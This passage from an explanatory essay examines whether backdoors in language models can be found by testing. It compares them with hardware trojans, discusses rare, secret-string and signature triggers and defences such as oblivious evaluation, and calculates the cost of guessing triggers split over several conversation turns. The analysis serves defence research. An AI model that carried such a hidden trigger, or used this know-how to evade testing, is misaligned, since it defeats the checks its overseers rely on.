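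Unlike ordinary testing, this method works better when the trigger is rarer. If 5% of conversations reach a ninth turn, a backdoor triggered by the ninth turn activates too often for the method to detect, but a test of 60 ordinary conversations has about a 95% chance of activating it. A random 20-character string is practically impossible to guess in testing, but as a trigger it is rare enough for the method to work in principle.

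The problem is the amount of data and computation required. Suppose, as a rough guide, that the VC dimension of a 7-billion-parameter model equals its number of parameters. Under the same proof, keeping mistakes below 5% would require an ε of about one in two trillion and about 420 billion labelled inputs for each new function. The general learning method also takes exponential time.

A fast defence exists for a class of functions whenever a fast algorithm can learn that class from examples. But if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no fast defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against all circuits of reasonable size. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a fast defence exists for shallow circuits, so the theory doesn't settle whether one exists for ordinary language models.

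Defence is sometimes much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If the input bits are random, about one input in a billion reaches a particular leaf 30 checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million ends at that depth or beyond. An input that does so is suspicious, and the defender can detect it by running the tree once.

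Looking for rare combinations of values inside a function is much like looking for rare nodes in a chip, but it doesn't work for every kind of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula still receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so a tester would find no rare combinations. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a rare combination, so whether the search succeeds depends on how the attacker wrote the function.

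A defender can also try to neutralise the backdoor without recognising the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, does this for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. The idea resembles the disguised inputs that Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed for chips. To evaluate a linear function f at x, the defender can pick a random r and compute f(x + r) − f(r). Each input looks random on its own, so neither is likely to be the trigger. Text has no obvious equivalent, since the sum of a request and a random message isn't a request that a model can answer.

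### A secret code in a chip

A chip's trigger can be a long secret code too. If a trojan fires only when a 128-bit input equals one particular value, trying every value at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. But the trojan needs gates to compare the input with the code. Gohil and colleagues point out that someone who adds a trojan at the factory needs free space for the gates and their wires. An inspector who takes the chip apart can look for gates that aren't in the intended layout. Neither inspection nor testing is guaranteed to find a trojan, since trojans designed to evade particular hardware detectors have succeeded.

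A language model can have a backdoor without any added parts, and researchers have no agreed way to determine what a group of weights does.

### Splitting the secret over several turns

A secret spread over several turns is no harder to guess than the same secret in one turn. There are 62²⁰, or about 7 × 10³⁵, strings of 20 letters and digits. If the attacker splits one across four turns of five characters, each turn has 62⁵ possibilities, and the four turns together have (62⁵)⁴ = 62²⁰.

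Splitting the trigger can make it much easier to guess. If the tester can tell when each piece is right, for example because part of the trigger already activates the backdoor, they need at most 4 × 62⁵ guesses, or about 3.7 billion.

The tester may not need to see any progress if the trigger keeps it after wrong guesses. Suppose an agent records each correct piece in persistent memory and ignores wrong ones. The tester can try all 916 million five-character strings, one per session, and go through the full set four times without clearing the memory. Each pass supplies at least the next missing piece, so the backdoor fires within the same 3.7 billion guesses.

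If the transcript holds the progress instead, the context limit caps the number of guesses in each conversation. A conversation with room for 1,000 guesses contains about 41 billion ways to choose four guesses in order, so the tester would still need at least 1.7 × 10²⁵ conversations. If a wrong guess resets the trigger, the split barely helps the tester.

If a signature is split over several turns, the model can't check it until the last piece arrives, so there may be no partial progress for a test to find. But the split gives the attacker no advantage, because the whole transcript is one long input to the model, and finding a transcript that triggers the backdoor still requires forging a signature.
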